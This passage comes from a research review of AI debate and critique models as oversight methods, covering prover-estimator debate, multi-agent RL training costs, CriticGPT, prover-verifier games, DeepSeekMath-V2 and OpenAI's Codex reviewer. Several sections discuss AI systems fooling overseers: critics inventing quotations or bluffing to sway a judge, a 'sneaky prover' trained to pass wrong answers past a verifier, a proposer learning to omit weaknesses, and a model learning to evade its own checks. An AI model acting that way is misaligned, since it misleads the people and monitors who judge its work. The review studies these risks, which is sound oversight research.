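Writing everything down also loses much of debate's appeal. A later paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a large change to a program. Under the earlier protocol, the coding model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

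### Making the accuser find the error

Prover-estimator debate makes it possible again to examine only a small part of the argument. The prover splits its answer into claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then has to choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until it reaches something a person can judge.

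This changes who loses when nobody can find the flaw. In the RSA example, the estimator can give both of the prover's claims the same middling probability. The prover can't locate the factors any better than the estimator can, so it can't reliably identify which probability is wrong or in which direction, and on average it gains nothing from the false argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this with computation comparable to the prover's.

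An honest prover can also lose, because an estimator can defeat a true argument by being slightly too doubtful about many of its claims. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for the truth only if the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its claims change slightly.

A long chain of reasoning is unstable. If 30 independent steps must all hold, lowering each step's probability from 99.9% to 97% lowers the chance that the conclusion holds from 97% to 40%. A case based on many separate pieces of evidence is much more stable. If 31 independent observations each point to the truth with a probability of 90%, and the conclusion follows the majority, reducing that probability to 87% makes almost no difference. If the only good argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. The researchers consider this the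 safe way to fail, but a developer would have to withhold reward from some correct work, possibly including proofs that depend on every line.

The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers who joined later found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wrote that it was always possible to reject every argument that might hide a flaw. She and Christiano had wanted a way to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one that is just as long and delicate. The new protocol doesn't provide this, so its usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which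 nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open the question of when people can find enough independent evidence in practice.

Training a model this way is also difficult. The proof constructs the estimator's strategy in response to a fixed prover, but in self-play both keep changing. Each round must also count for more than all the earlier ones together, so that an honest prover who is proved right only in a late round still comes out ahead. If an argument tolerates errors of 5 percentage points, the stakes must grow at least 20-fold per round, so the fifth round counts at least 160,000 times as much as the first. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for a working training algorithm.

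No published work is known to have trained a language model at scale with either protocol. Brown-Cohen also took part in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, but the critic there wrote a short free-form objection without estimating probabilities or splitting the solution into claims. The proofs show that honest strategies can win under certain rules, but not that reinforcement learning would find those strategies.

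### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues think a dishonest critic is acceptable because the developer deploys only the proposer's first answer. The payoff table and DeepMind's stress test both give some support to this view. In the table, the proposer's reward was 0.40 for being right and 0.10 for being wrong even against the forceful critic, which lied about every right answer. In the stress test, the proposer improved about as much against a critic told to mislead the judge as against an ordinary one.

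But a lying critic might affect more than accuracy on mathematics. In DeepMind's experiment, the proposer and the critic shared the same weights, so every reward for a successful lie also updated the model that would be deployed. Rewarding the critic for inventing quotations could teach the model that the ends justify the means, which is the lesson Kenton and colleagues fear a model would learn from cheating on tests. The critic's different prompt may confine the habit to that role, but DeepMind didn't test this. Separate weights would reduce the risk, though Kenton and colleagues note that they would double the memory required.

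Training against a hostile critic could also lead the proposer to leave out weaknesses. Suppose a research plan that states its main weakness survives 50% of its debates, because the critic quotes the admission against it, while the same plan without the admission survives 70%. Training would then favour omitting the admission. A final-answer score in mathematics wouldn't reveal this problem, but it matters on fuzzy tasks, where developers also want answers to be candid about weaknesses.

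The critic's honesty matters most if the developer also wants to use the critic after training. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras keep the critic running at deployment, and users trust an answer only if the critic doesn't object. This is useless if the critic always objects. If 30% of answers are wrong and the critic objects to every answer, the chance of a mistake after an objection is still 30%. If it objected to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection would raise that chance to 77%. A developer that sometimes ran full debates to catch misbehaviour would also need a critic whose objections were informative.

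The critic Kenton and colleagues ended up with often made only superficial attempts to sway the judge. They don't defend it, but they consider this tolerable as long as the proposer keeps improving. That is reasonable if the critic is a separate model that the developer discards, but much less so if it shares weights with the released model.

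## Does debate fit the reinforcement-learning systems that developers run?

Most reinforcement-learning systems for language models are built for one model that works alone and a fixed grader that scores the result. Debate adds an opponent that also learns. This changes what a reward means, how long each attempt takes, and which attempts the system can fairly compare.

### One model, many attempts

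In the usual training loop, the model makes several independent attempts at the same prompt and a grader scores each one. The system compares each score with the group's average, and a single update makes the better attempts more likely. The most common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek popularised with its R1 model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GRPO is rapidly becoming the standard for training agents.

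GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the four attempts in a group earn 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first attempt more likely and the last one less likely. Every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, even if a single step ruined it, as the formulas in *ProAS* (2026) show.

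The attempts don't depend on one another, so the system can run them in parallel on whatever processors are free. GRPO also saves memory because it doesn't need the second network that older algorithms trained to predict the reward. Engineers also call that network a critic, but it only outputs a number and is unrelated to the critic in a debate. The memory savings are part of GRPO's appeal, and debate with a separate critic model would reduce them by adding a second network again.

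### What a second player changes

With a fixed grader, the same answer can have the same expected reward throughout training. In a debate, a solution that received 0.75 early on might later receive 0.40, because the critic has learned to find its mistake or to bluff about it. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. They note that rewards in such games are already noisy, and that an opponent whose strategy keeps changing, a problem known as non-stationarity, makes learning harder still.

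The players also have to wait for each other, because the critic can't start until the solution is finished and the judge can't start until the critique is. *FlexMARL* (Jiang, Sang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delays in an online retailer's multi-agent assistant. Most exchanges finished quickly, but the slowest took nearly 170 seconds, and the training update couldn't begin until it was done. Each extra turn makes such a delay more likely. If one reply in 1,000 is very slow, a batch of 500 single answers has a 39% chance of containing at least one slow reply. A batch of 500 debates with two replies each has a 63% chance.

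Debate also makes attempts harder to compare. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stronger-MAS* that GRPO's comparison is fair only if all the attempts in a group respond to the same prompt. Eight complete debates on one problem produce eight comparable solutions, but the critiques aren't comparable, because each critic's prompt includes a different solution and a critique of a hopeless solution wins easily. Each critique is therefore in a group of its own.

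Putting both roles into one group would be worse. Suppose two solutions receive rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and their critiques receive 0.2 and 0.4. The group's average is 0.5, so the update would reinforce even the weaker solution and discourage even the better critique.

The reward curve also becomes hard to interpret. The proposer's win rate stays flat if the proposer and the critic improve at the same rate, but also if neither is learning or if they are cycling through strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. Researchers can check accuracy instead on mathematics problems, but not on fuzzy tasks.

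### Workarounds in published runs

Liu and colleagues used one set of weights for both players, as Kenton and colleagues did. This saves memory, and any improvement in one role immediately gives the other a stronger opponent. But the same weights are then trained toward opposite goals, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning.

Liu and colleagues kept a separate running average of the reward for each role in each game. They calculated the advantage by subtracting the updated average from each new reward. Suppose the second player in a game has averaged 0.20 and now wins, for a reward of 1. If the new result counts for 5% of the running average, the average rises to 0.24 and the advantage is 0.76. Without these separate averages, the models gradually stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty thoughts before each move,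 which the researchers call "thinking collapse".

Kenton and colleagues solved the grouping problem by picking one turn at random, keeping the debate before it fixed, and generating alternatives for that turn, which all respond to the same prompt. But the other turns don't train the model. The developer keeps only the solution, yet about half of the groups train it in a debate with one critique, and only about a third in a debate that also has a rebuttal.

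Arnesen and colleagues sampled two speeches at every turn of the player they were training and continued the debate from each. Two turns per player gave four endings and three comparisons, but ten turns would give 1,024 endings. Zhao and colleagues avoid this growth by continuing only from the best-scoring candidate at each turn. Their method needs a score after every turn, which their tasks can provide, for example by running a program's tests. Using it for debate would require the judge to rule on unfinished debates.

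Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter, which gave the players more time to adjust to each other. They ran matches between saved versions of the two players, called cross-play, which can show progress even when the win rate stays flat. The proposer has improved if its version from 30% of the way through training beats a given critic more often than its version from 25% does. Arnesen and colleagues ran a full tournament between saved versions and had them debate each question twice with the sides swapped, because some answers are easier to defend.

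These extra debates only measure progress, and a tournament among ten saved versions takes 45 pairings. The results reflect only skill at winning, so a critic that has learned to bluff better will appear to have improved.

### A rough cost comparison

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate needs more training steps, complicates the software and makes reinforcement learning harder in general. They don't quantify the extra compute, but their design allows a rough estimate. The figures in the table are calculated rather than measured. They assume eight attempts per group, which is a guess, and eight judge votes per attempt, as in their experiment. A solution counts as 1 unit of compute, a critique or rebuttal as 0.5, and a vote as 0.1 because the judge is a smaller model.

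| For every eight solutions that train the proposer | Judge alone (RLAIF) | With a critique | With a critique and a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions written | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Critiques written | 0 | 16 | 17 |
| Rebuttals written | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Judge votes | 64 | 128 | 192 |
| Total cost in units | 14.4 | 29.8 | 49.7 |
| Cost relative to RLAIF | 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

In the middle column, the proposer's group accounts for 18.4 of the 29.8 units, because each of its eight solutions gets a critique and eight votes. The critic's group accounts for the other 11.4. It needs only one more solution but eight more critiques, and the judge has to vote on all of them.

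The ratio depends on the assumptions. If the critic thinks for as long as the proposer, a critique costs as much as a solution, and debate costs 2.6 times as much as RLAIF. A cheaper judge wouldn't help much, because even with free votes the table's one-critique debate would cost 17 units compared with 8 for RLAIF, about twice as much. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment, where the judge answered with a single token, judging cost about $3 per question while writing the solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500.

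The lower learning rate also adds compute. If a quarter of the learning rate means four times as many updates, debate needs about eight times as much compute as RLAIF in total. This is probably near the upper end, since Kenton and colleagues say only that debate took longer to reach its peak. The estimate leaves out the compute for the updates themselves, which is higher for debate because the critiques also train the model. It assumes the critic shares the model's weights, because a separate critic would double the memory needed.

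With the budget for the one-critique debate in the table, a developer could instead keep a single grader and spend 3.4 times as much on each vote, for example by using a larger judge or letting it reason for longer. In Elasky and colleagues' grading experiments, a stronger judge removed most of debate's advantage over consultancy. Debate may still be the better use of that budget, since it kept DeepMind's judge reliable for longer during training, but a developer would have to test both.

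### Tools outside the large companies

Software limited the early experiments. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues chose direct preference optimisation over standard reinforcement learning because it was easier to implement and tune. To save memory, they trained only small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights. In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues still found that four major public training packages (TRL, VERL, AReaL and OpenRLHF) mainly supported single-agent training.

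Zhao and colleagues built their own system, which can train one shared model or a separate model for each role. On planning tasks, it raised accuracy to 96% to 99.5%, compared with 14% to 47% for ordinary single-agent training. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and ran on eight H100 processors, the same number Liu and colleagues used for self-play. A university group could therefore afford to train several roles together, at least with small models.

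*Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a system that trains several agents on one pool of processors, with shared or separate weights. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) reduces waiting by having a grading model evaluate finished work while other attempts are still running. *AgentJet* (2026) lets researchers switch between shared and separate models without rewriting the game or the reward. The paper also describes training a single translation model through a cycle of proposing, reviewing and modifying. As in DeepMind's version of debate, the extra turns are used to train the one model that a developer would deploy.

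Running several agents efficiently is still difficult. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a few central agents handled more than 76% of the requests while the others were mostly idle. When each agent had its own reserved hardware, average utilisation during updates was only 18.8%. Their system made training up to 7.3 times as fast as with existing multi-agent software. Debate should leave less hardware idle, because a proposer and a critic with shared weights can use the same processors. Only the judge, which is never trained, needs separate hardware.

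Most of this work concerns cooperating agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 selected works, of which eight organise agents as a debate and four use a debate reward. Zhang cautions that the selection doesn't represent the whole field. A tool built for cooperating agents could run a debate with a different reward function, but it wouldn't keep the critic from overwhelming the judge.

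The games in self-play research avoid that problem as well. *Stratagem* (2026) explains that the game engine determines who won, so no human annotator or reward model is needed. A model can't win noughts and crosses by persuasion. The success of self-play on games therefore shows that the training loop can handle two players, but not that it can handle a judge they can fool.

### Complexity that developers already accept

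Adding a short critique after an agent finishes an attempt is a modest change compared with the elaborate software that training agents already requires. The model may edit files, run programs and wait for the results, and each attempt needs its own isolated computer environment. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate service that handles all of this, because existing systems mixed it so closely with the training code that they were hard to maintain. The service is part of NVIDIA's public training tools.

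Moonshot AI trains its Kimi K2.5 model to direct other agents. According to the company's page on Kimi, the model can create up to 100 sub-agents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps, far more than any published debate has involved. But *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot updates only the directing model, not the sub-agents, because updating them all together makes it unclear which agent was responsible for the result and can make training unstable.

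This is the best public evidence that co-training deters developers, because a developer that could run 100 agents at once chose to train only one of them. The comparison with debate is imperfect, since branching a debate at one turn makes it fairly clear which response earned the reward and so mostly avoids the credit problem. Instability remains, and DeepMind had to lower the learning rate because of it. A developer could follow Moonshot and freeze the critic, but the evidence is mixed on whether debate would still help.

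*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes another approach, in which DeepSeek alternated between improving a verifier, which looks for faults in mathematical proofs, and using it to train a proof generator. An additional check reduced how many faults the verifier invented. DeepSeek was therefore willing to run a system about as complex as a debate, with two trained roles and a safeguard against false objections. Because the training alternates, neither role has to adapt to an opponent that changes at every step, but the developer has to manage the switches between phases.

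OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, use several agents. Zhang notes that neither company discloses whether it uses reinforcement learning to train the coordination between those agents. The companies' systems may be able to train two roles at once, but the public evidence doesn't establish this.

Even a developer with suitable software needs a reason to make training competitive. In August 2026, *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* reported a controlled experiment in which rewarding a model for beating an opponent gave no net gain over a baseline without competition. The paper also notes that gains from reasoning methods often come from added structure or extra samples. This was one experiment in one field, and DeepMind found a benefit in mathematics, but a developer can't assume that competition will improve results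 enough to justify the additional engineering.

### Debating the work of long-running agents

Long tasks increase the compute needed for each attempt, but they make the debate a smaller part of the total. An agent might work for an hour, and a critic might then read the record and write a paragraph. Reading a token takes a model much less compute than writing one. If a critique takes a quarter as much compute as an attempt and a vote takes a twentieth, a one-critique debate totals 19.4 units and RLAIF totals 11.2, so the ratio falls from 2.1 to about 1.7. The critic's group also needs only one long attempt for all of its critiques. A minute of criticism would also add little delay to an hour of work.

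The saving disappears if the judge has to read the whole record for each of its eight votes. A developer could avoid this by showing the judge only the passages the two sides quote, as in the experiments that hid the story from the judge, where debate helped most. Kenton and colleagues think methods like debate are most needed for tasks such as summarizing coding agents' records.

Other difficulties grow with the length of the task. A critic may need to run the agent's program to show that it fails, which requires a copy of the agent's environment for every critique. And when a critic identifies the one bad step in an attempt, GRPO can't use that information, because it applies the same penalty to every step. Researchers would need a different algorithm to target that step.

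### Barrier, deterrent or excuse?

Until about 2025, infrastructure was a barrier for researchers outside the large companies. The public packages didn't support a second player, so researchers who wanted one had to simplify their experiments or write their own software.

Google DeepMind's reinforcement-learning systems could handle debate by 2026, since Kenton and colleagues updated all the weights of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in both roles. The other large developers could probably have done the same, judging by the agent systems they run and the training that Moonshot and DeepSeek describe, but none of them has published an attempt.

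Infrastructure was more likely a deterrent. A team that adopts debate has to pay perhaps two to eight times as much for this part of training and balance two players that can destabilise each other. In DeepMind's result, the benefit was a gain of about 2 percentage points and a judge that stayed reliable for longer. This explanation is also an inference, and it depends as much on the size of the benefit as on the cost. Moonshot did a great deal of engineering to train a model that directs other agents, presumably because it expected a better product.

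No developer is known to have publicly used infrastructure to justify avoiding debate, so there is no public basis for calling it an excuse. A fairer test of developers' choice would compare training with debate to training with a stronger single judge on the same budget, but no published run is known to have done this.

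## Did critique models carry part of debate into production?

Critique models keep the part of debate in which one model points out the flaws in another model's answer. OpenAI published early work on them in 2022, and by late 2025 a much more capable successor was reviewing programmers' code in a commercial product. There is less evidence that developers use critique models to supply the reward when training the models they release. The published methods reward the critic for being accurate or useful, not for defeating the model it criticises.

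### Models that criticise summaries

William Saunders had worked with Barnes and Christiano on the debates between people that got stuck on obfuscated arguments. At OpenAI, he helped study a much shorter exchange. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate critiques that people had written, mostly of summaries. In one example, a story about a kind king ends by naming him "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

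Saunders and colleagues used debate's analogy to complexity theory to explain why critiques might help. In ordinary RLHF, people have to find the flaws in an answer themselves, whereas in a two-step debate a model finds them and people only decide whether each one is real. By this analogy, two-step debate could settle a range of problems one level above RLHF's. The researchers tested only how useful the critiques were, and didn't use them as a reward.

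People who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it than people working alone, in roughly the same time. To check that the extra flaws were real, the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some summaries and record what it was. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the readers' critiques valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the help didn't noticeably lower the quality of what people reported. It also made readers stricter, as they found fault with 78% of model-written summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

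People could check these summaries unaided in about ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether critiques help when people can't judge the answer at all.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model points out all the flaws it can detect. They had the model write two answers and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model estimated which answer was less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, and people judged how serious each criticism was. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting something that it doesn't put into its critiques.

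The gap appeared with summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but not with addition or multiple-choice reading questions. For summaries, it didn't shrink as the models got larger. Some of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws, because a model could learn that a certain writing style tends to go with poor answers without knowing what is wrong with a particular one. But if some of it does, a critic that only imitates people will leave out flaws it could have reported. A critic in a debate has a reason to report them if the judge will believe it.

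### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved from summaries to programming answers, most of them from the pipeline OpenAI used for RLHF. A critique of a program is hard to rate without knowing what is wrong with the code. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

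Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program. They knew about at least one serious bug, so they could tell which critiques had found it. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, was trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Models trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better.

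A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues used a search to control this tradeoff. CriticGPT writes a critique as a series of quoted passages with a comment on each. The search makes it quote a passage, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats the process from each. Four rounds give 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates. The search then picks the critique with the highest total of reward-model score plus a bonus for each quoted passage.

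Suppose a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and one with five comments scores 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, and the search picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, and it picks the long one. OpenAI could make the critic more thorough or more cautious by changing the bonus, without retraining it. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required collecting separate human ratings and training a model on them.

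### How it compared with people

The human reviewers came from the group of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, and contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the difference, in order of importance, to people's shorter reviews, occasional gaps in their knowledge, and some bugs being hard to spot. They note that some programmers could surely have done better.

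The paper's abstract reports that contractors preferred model critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases involving bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the same 63% as a preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's. Because the two accounts differ, the figure is uncertain evidence that CriticGPT outperformed people on these bugs.

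People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. These human-CriticGPT teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT by itself but reported fewer invented or trivial problems, because the people deleted some of its comments. People reviewing alone still made the fewest false claims. According to OpenAI, a second trainer preferred a team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

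The critic also found problems outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the critic's effect, because it seems to compare answers the critic had already flagged with a general sample. But the results do show that the existing training data contained mistakes that a critic could help people find.

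McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews lead to a better model, but didn't test this. They warned that a critic may introduce consistent errors of its own into the labels, and acknowledged that a single critique may be much weaker than a full debate.

### Did OpenAI use it?

In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models" into its RLHF labeling pipeline, and that it planned to scale up the research and put it into practice. The work had started, but OpenAI did not say that a critic was already helping to produce training data.

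The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned the integration, while Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT to Review GPT-4's Performance* reported that CriticGPT itself was already being integrated. Both reports appear to be based on OpenAI's announcement, so neither is independent evidence of use.

The clearest later statement is in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025). They write that CriticGPT, which Maja Trębacz had also worked on, shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They are discussing code review in large projects, so this doesn't rule out that OpenAI used a similar critic to help its labellers, though no known public statement confirms that it did.

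### A liar that trains against a verifier

That same summer, OpenAI published a method closer to debate. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, the prover, that solves primary-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. The helpful prover tries to write a correct solution that convinces a much smaller model, the verifier, while the sneaky prover tries to convince it with a wrong one.

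The reward depends on both the answer key and the verifier. Suppose a solution gets a verifier score 1.5 above the average for its group. In the helpful role, the prover earns +1.5 if the solution is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, these rewards are reversed. Any solution below the average earns −1. After each round of training, the researchers use the answer key to train a fresh verifier on solutions from all the provers so far, then train the provers against it.

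Later verifiers were harder to fool. People given 45 seconds per solution also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check as its training progressed. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy further but made the solutions hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of accuracy that comes with clearer solutions a "legibility tax".

Two of the results are relevant to how a developer might set up debate. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because a prover of the same size can predict the verifier's mistakes. This is a reason not to use a copy of the trained model as its judge. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because it shared weights with the sneaky prover, which was learning to give wrong answers. DeepMind's proposer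 and critic also share weights, but the critic learns to attack answers instead of writing false ones.

The game has an adversary, which CriticGPT lacked, but it is not a debate because the verifier sees one solution at a time and neither prover can point out flaws in the other's work. Kirchner and colleagues compare it to consultancy. Their training also required known correct answers throughout, so the method doesn't yet apply to tasks without clear right answers. OpenAI is not publicly known to have trained a released model this way.

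### The reviewer that reached users

OpenAI did put a successor to CriticGPT into production, as the code reviewer in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It reads a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a program, and comments on likely bugs. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the rest of the project and run code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, according to Trębacz and colleagues. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) said that it also reviewed every pull request inside the company. She presented the work as scalable oversight in practice, the research aim that debate was meant to serve.

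People soon stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in order to be right more often. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the time saved by correct comments against the effort of checking every comment and the extra damage from wrong ones. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If half the comments are correct, each one saves 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average. If only 30% are correct, each one wastes 6 minutes on average, and the reviewer should not post them. A critic in a zero-sum debate is instead rewarded for raising such doubtful objections whenever the judge believes enough of the false ones.

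When OpenAI trains Codex models to write code, it rewards them using automated checks that are separate from the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues explain that it matters less if these checks are oversensitive, since no programmer has to read the false alarms. The checks may also use information about the task that a reviewer wouldn't have. The researchers call some of the checks reward models but don't specify whether these write critiques. There is no public evidence that the model-based checks in OpenAI's training work like the critic in its product.

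The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. Code changes followed 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on human ones. OpenAI thinks the similarity of these rates suggests that the reviewer still works. But the rates cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they would not reflect a bug that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing.

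A general model can now act as a reviewer when given a prompt. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* recommends that developers building their own reviewer use GPT-5.5 with a page of instructions.

### Critics that set the reward

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a critic that does supply a reward. Its verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists the flaws, and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. This score is the main part of the reward for the model that writes proofs. The method goes beyond RLVR because a program can't check such proofs by comparing a final number, though mathematicians can still agree on whether a proof is valid.

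At first, DeepSeek rewarded the verifier only for matching experts' scores, so the verifier could earn full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if it had invented the flaw. DeepSeek then added a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores did not become less accurate. Like a rebuttal in debate, the meta-verifier challenges false objections, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the proof passes.

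The proof writer must also assess its own proof, and its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of that assessment. If the proof is worthless, the writer can earn 0.24 by accurately saying so but earns nothing by claiming that the proof is perfect. A good proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore gains by admitting a mistake it can't fix, whereas in a debate the critic could use that admission against it.

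As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder for the verifier to catch, so DeepSeek runs the verifier many times on each new proof and has the meta-verifier check any flaws it reports. Confirmed flaws lower the proof's label, and a proof with none gets full marks. DeepSeek then trains the verifier on these labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgement. But if the verifier misses a flaw in every run, training on the resulting label could teach it to approve the same flaw again.

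Other groups have adopted parts of this approach. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a meta-verifier to reward a proof verifier based on a 35-billion-parameter model, then accepts a proof only if eight readings all approve it. If each reading had an independent 30% chance of catching a flaw, eight readings would catch it 94% of the time. But if each also had an independent 3% chance of rejecting a good proof, the eight together would reject 22% of good proofs. *FABSVer* (2026) describes several methods that train one model both to solve problems and to check its own solutions. When an answer key exists, both tasks can use it as the reward, so the checker isn't rewarded for making a correct solution look wrong.

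### What survived and what didn't

The table compares the published methods with debate as Google DeepMind trained it.

| | Debate | CriticGPT | Prover-verifier games | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Codex reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who points out flaws? | The critic | The critic | Nobody | The verifier | The reviewer |
| Who hears about them? | A model judge | A human labeller | Nobody | The verifier scores the proof itself | A programmer |
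| What does the flaw-finder's reward depend on? | The judge rejecting the answer | People's rating of the critique | Not applicable | Accurate scores and real flaws | Not disclosed in detail |
| Can the answer's author reply? | In some versions | No | No | No, but it can revise its proof | Yes, if a person wrote it |
| Is the reward zero-sum? | Yes | No | No | No | None reported |
| Does the result train the answering model? | Yes | Planned, not confirmed | Yes, with an answer key | Yes | OpenAI uses separate checks |

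The use of a model to find flaws has carried over from debate into both products and training, but the use of an opponent that learns to defeat the answering model has not. The closest equivalent is the sneaky prover, which learns to fool the verifier instead.

One reading is that critique models brought the useful part of debate into practice in a more reliable form. When researchers grade answers without training on the grades, a single critique gives most of debate's benefit. Rewarding critics for accuracy also avoids the incentive to object to correct answers, which made DeepMind's critics hard to control. Developers could still add steps where needed, as DeepSeek did by having a second model check the first one's criticisms. On this reading, a developer that already has a good critic would gain little from having it debate an opponent.

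On the other reading, these critics lack the property meant to let supervision keep up with stronger models. Contractors can insert only bugs they understand, and experts can score only proofs they can follow. In debate, the critic is meant to improve because the proposer does, while the judge only has to settle the small point they end up disputing. A critic that doesn't adapt also gives the proposer a fixed target. DeepMind's preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than an ordinary model grader, although the evidence is thin.

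The difficulty of checking good work is already a practical concern. According to a summary of *The Verification Horizon* (2026), researchers at Qwen, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, argue that verifying that an agent's code does what the user wanted is now harder than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues are more optimistic. Their reviewer found many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But the test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, and when the reviewer had less computation, its performance fell faster on code written by models than on code written by people.

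The first reading has better support for tasks where experts can still label examples. DeepSeek's critic trained a strong proof writer, while the best published debate run raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points over a simpler grader. No published run has compared the two methods directly. The second reading concerns tasks where experts can no longer label examples, and neither critics nor debate has been shown to work on those. Critics may also get harder practice without a debate. Kirchner and colleagues suggest replacing contractors with the sneaky prover, which would write subtly wrong answers for critics to find. Critics would then no longer be limited to errors that contractors can invent, but training the sneaky prover still requires an answer key to identify which of its answers are wrong.

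## Is debate premature, or has it failed?

Eight years after it was proposed, debate has beaten an ordinary model grader in only one published training experiment, by about 2 percentage points on competition mathematics. Some researchers think the models or the budgets have been too small, and others think developers haven't needed the method yet. The UK AI Security Institute treats debate as unfinished in its safety case, while some critics expect it to fail on the systems it was designed for. More than one of these views could be right, but they lead to different predictions for the next experiments.

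### Were the models too weak?

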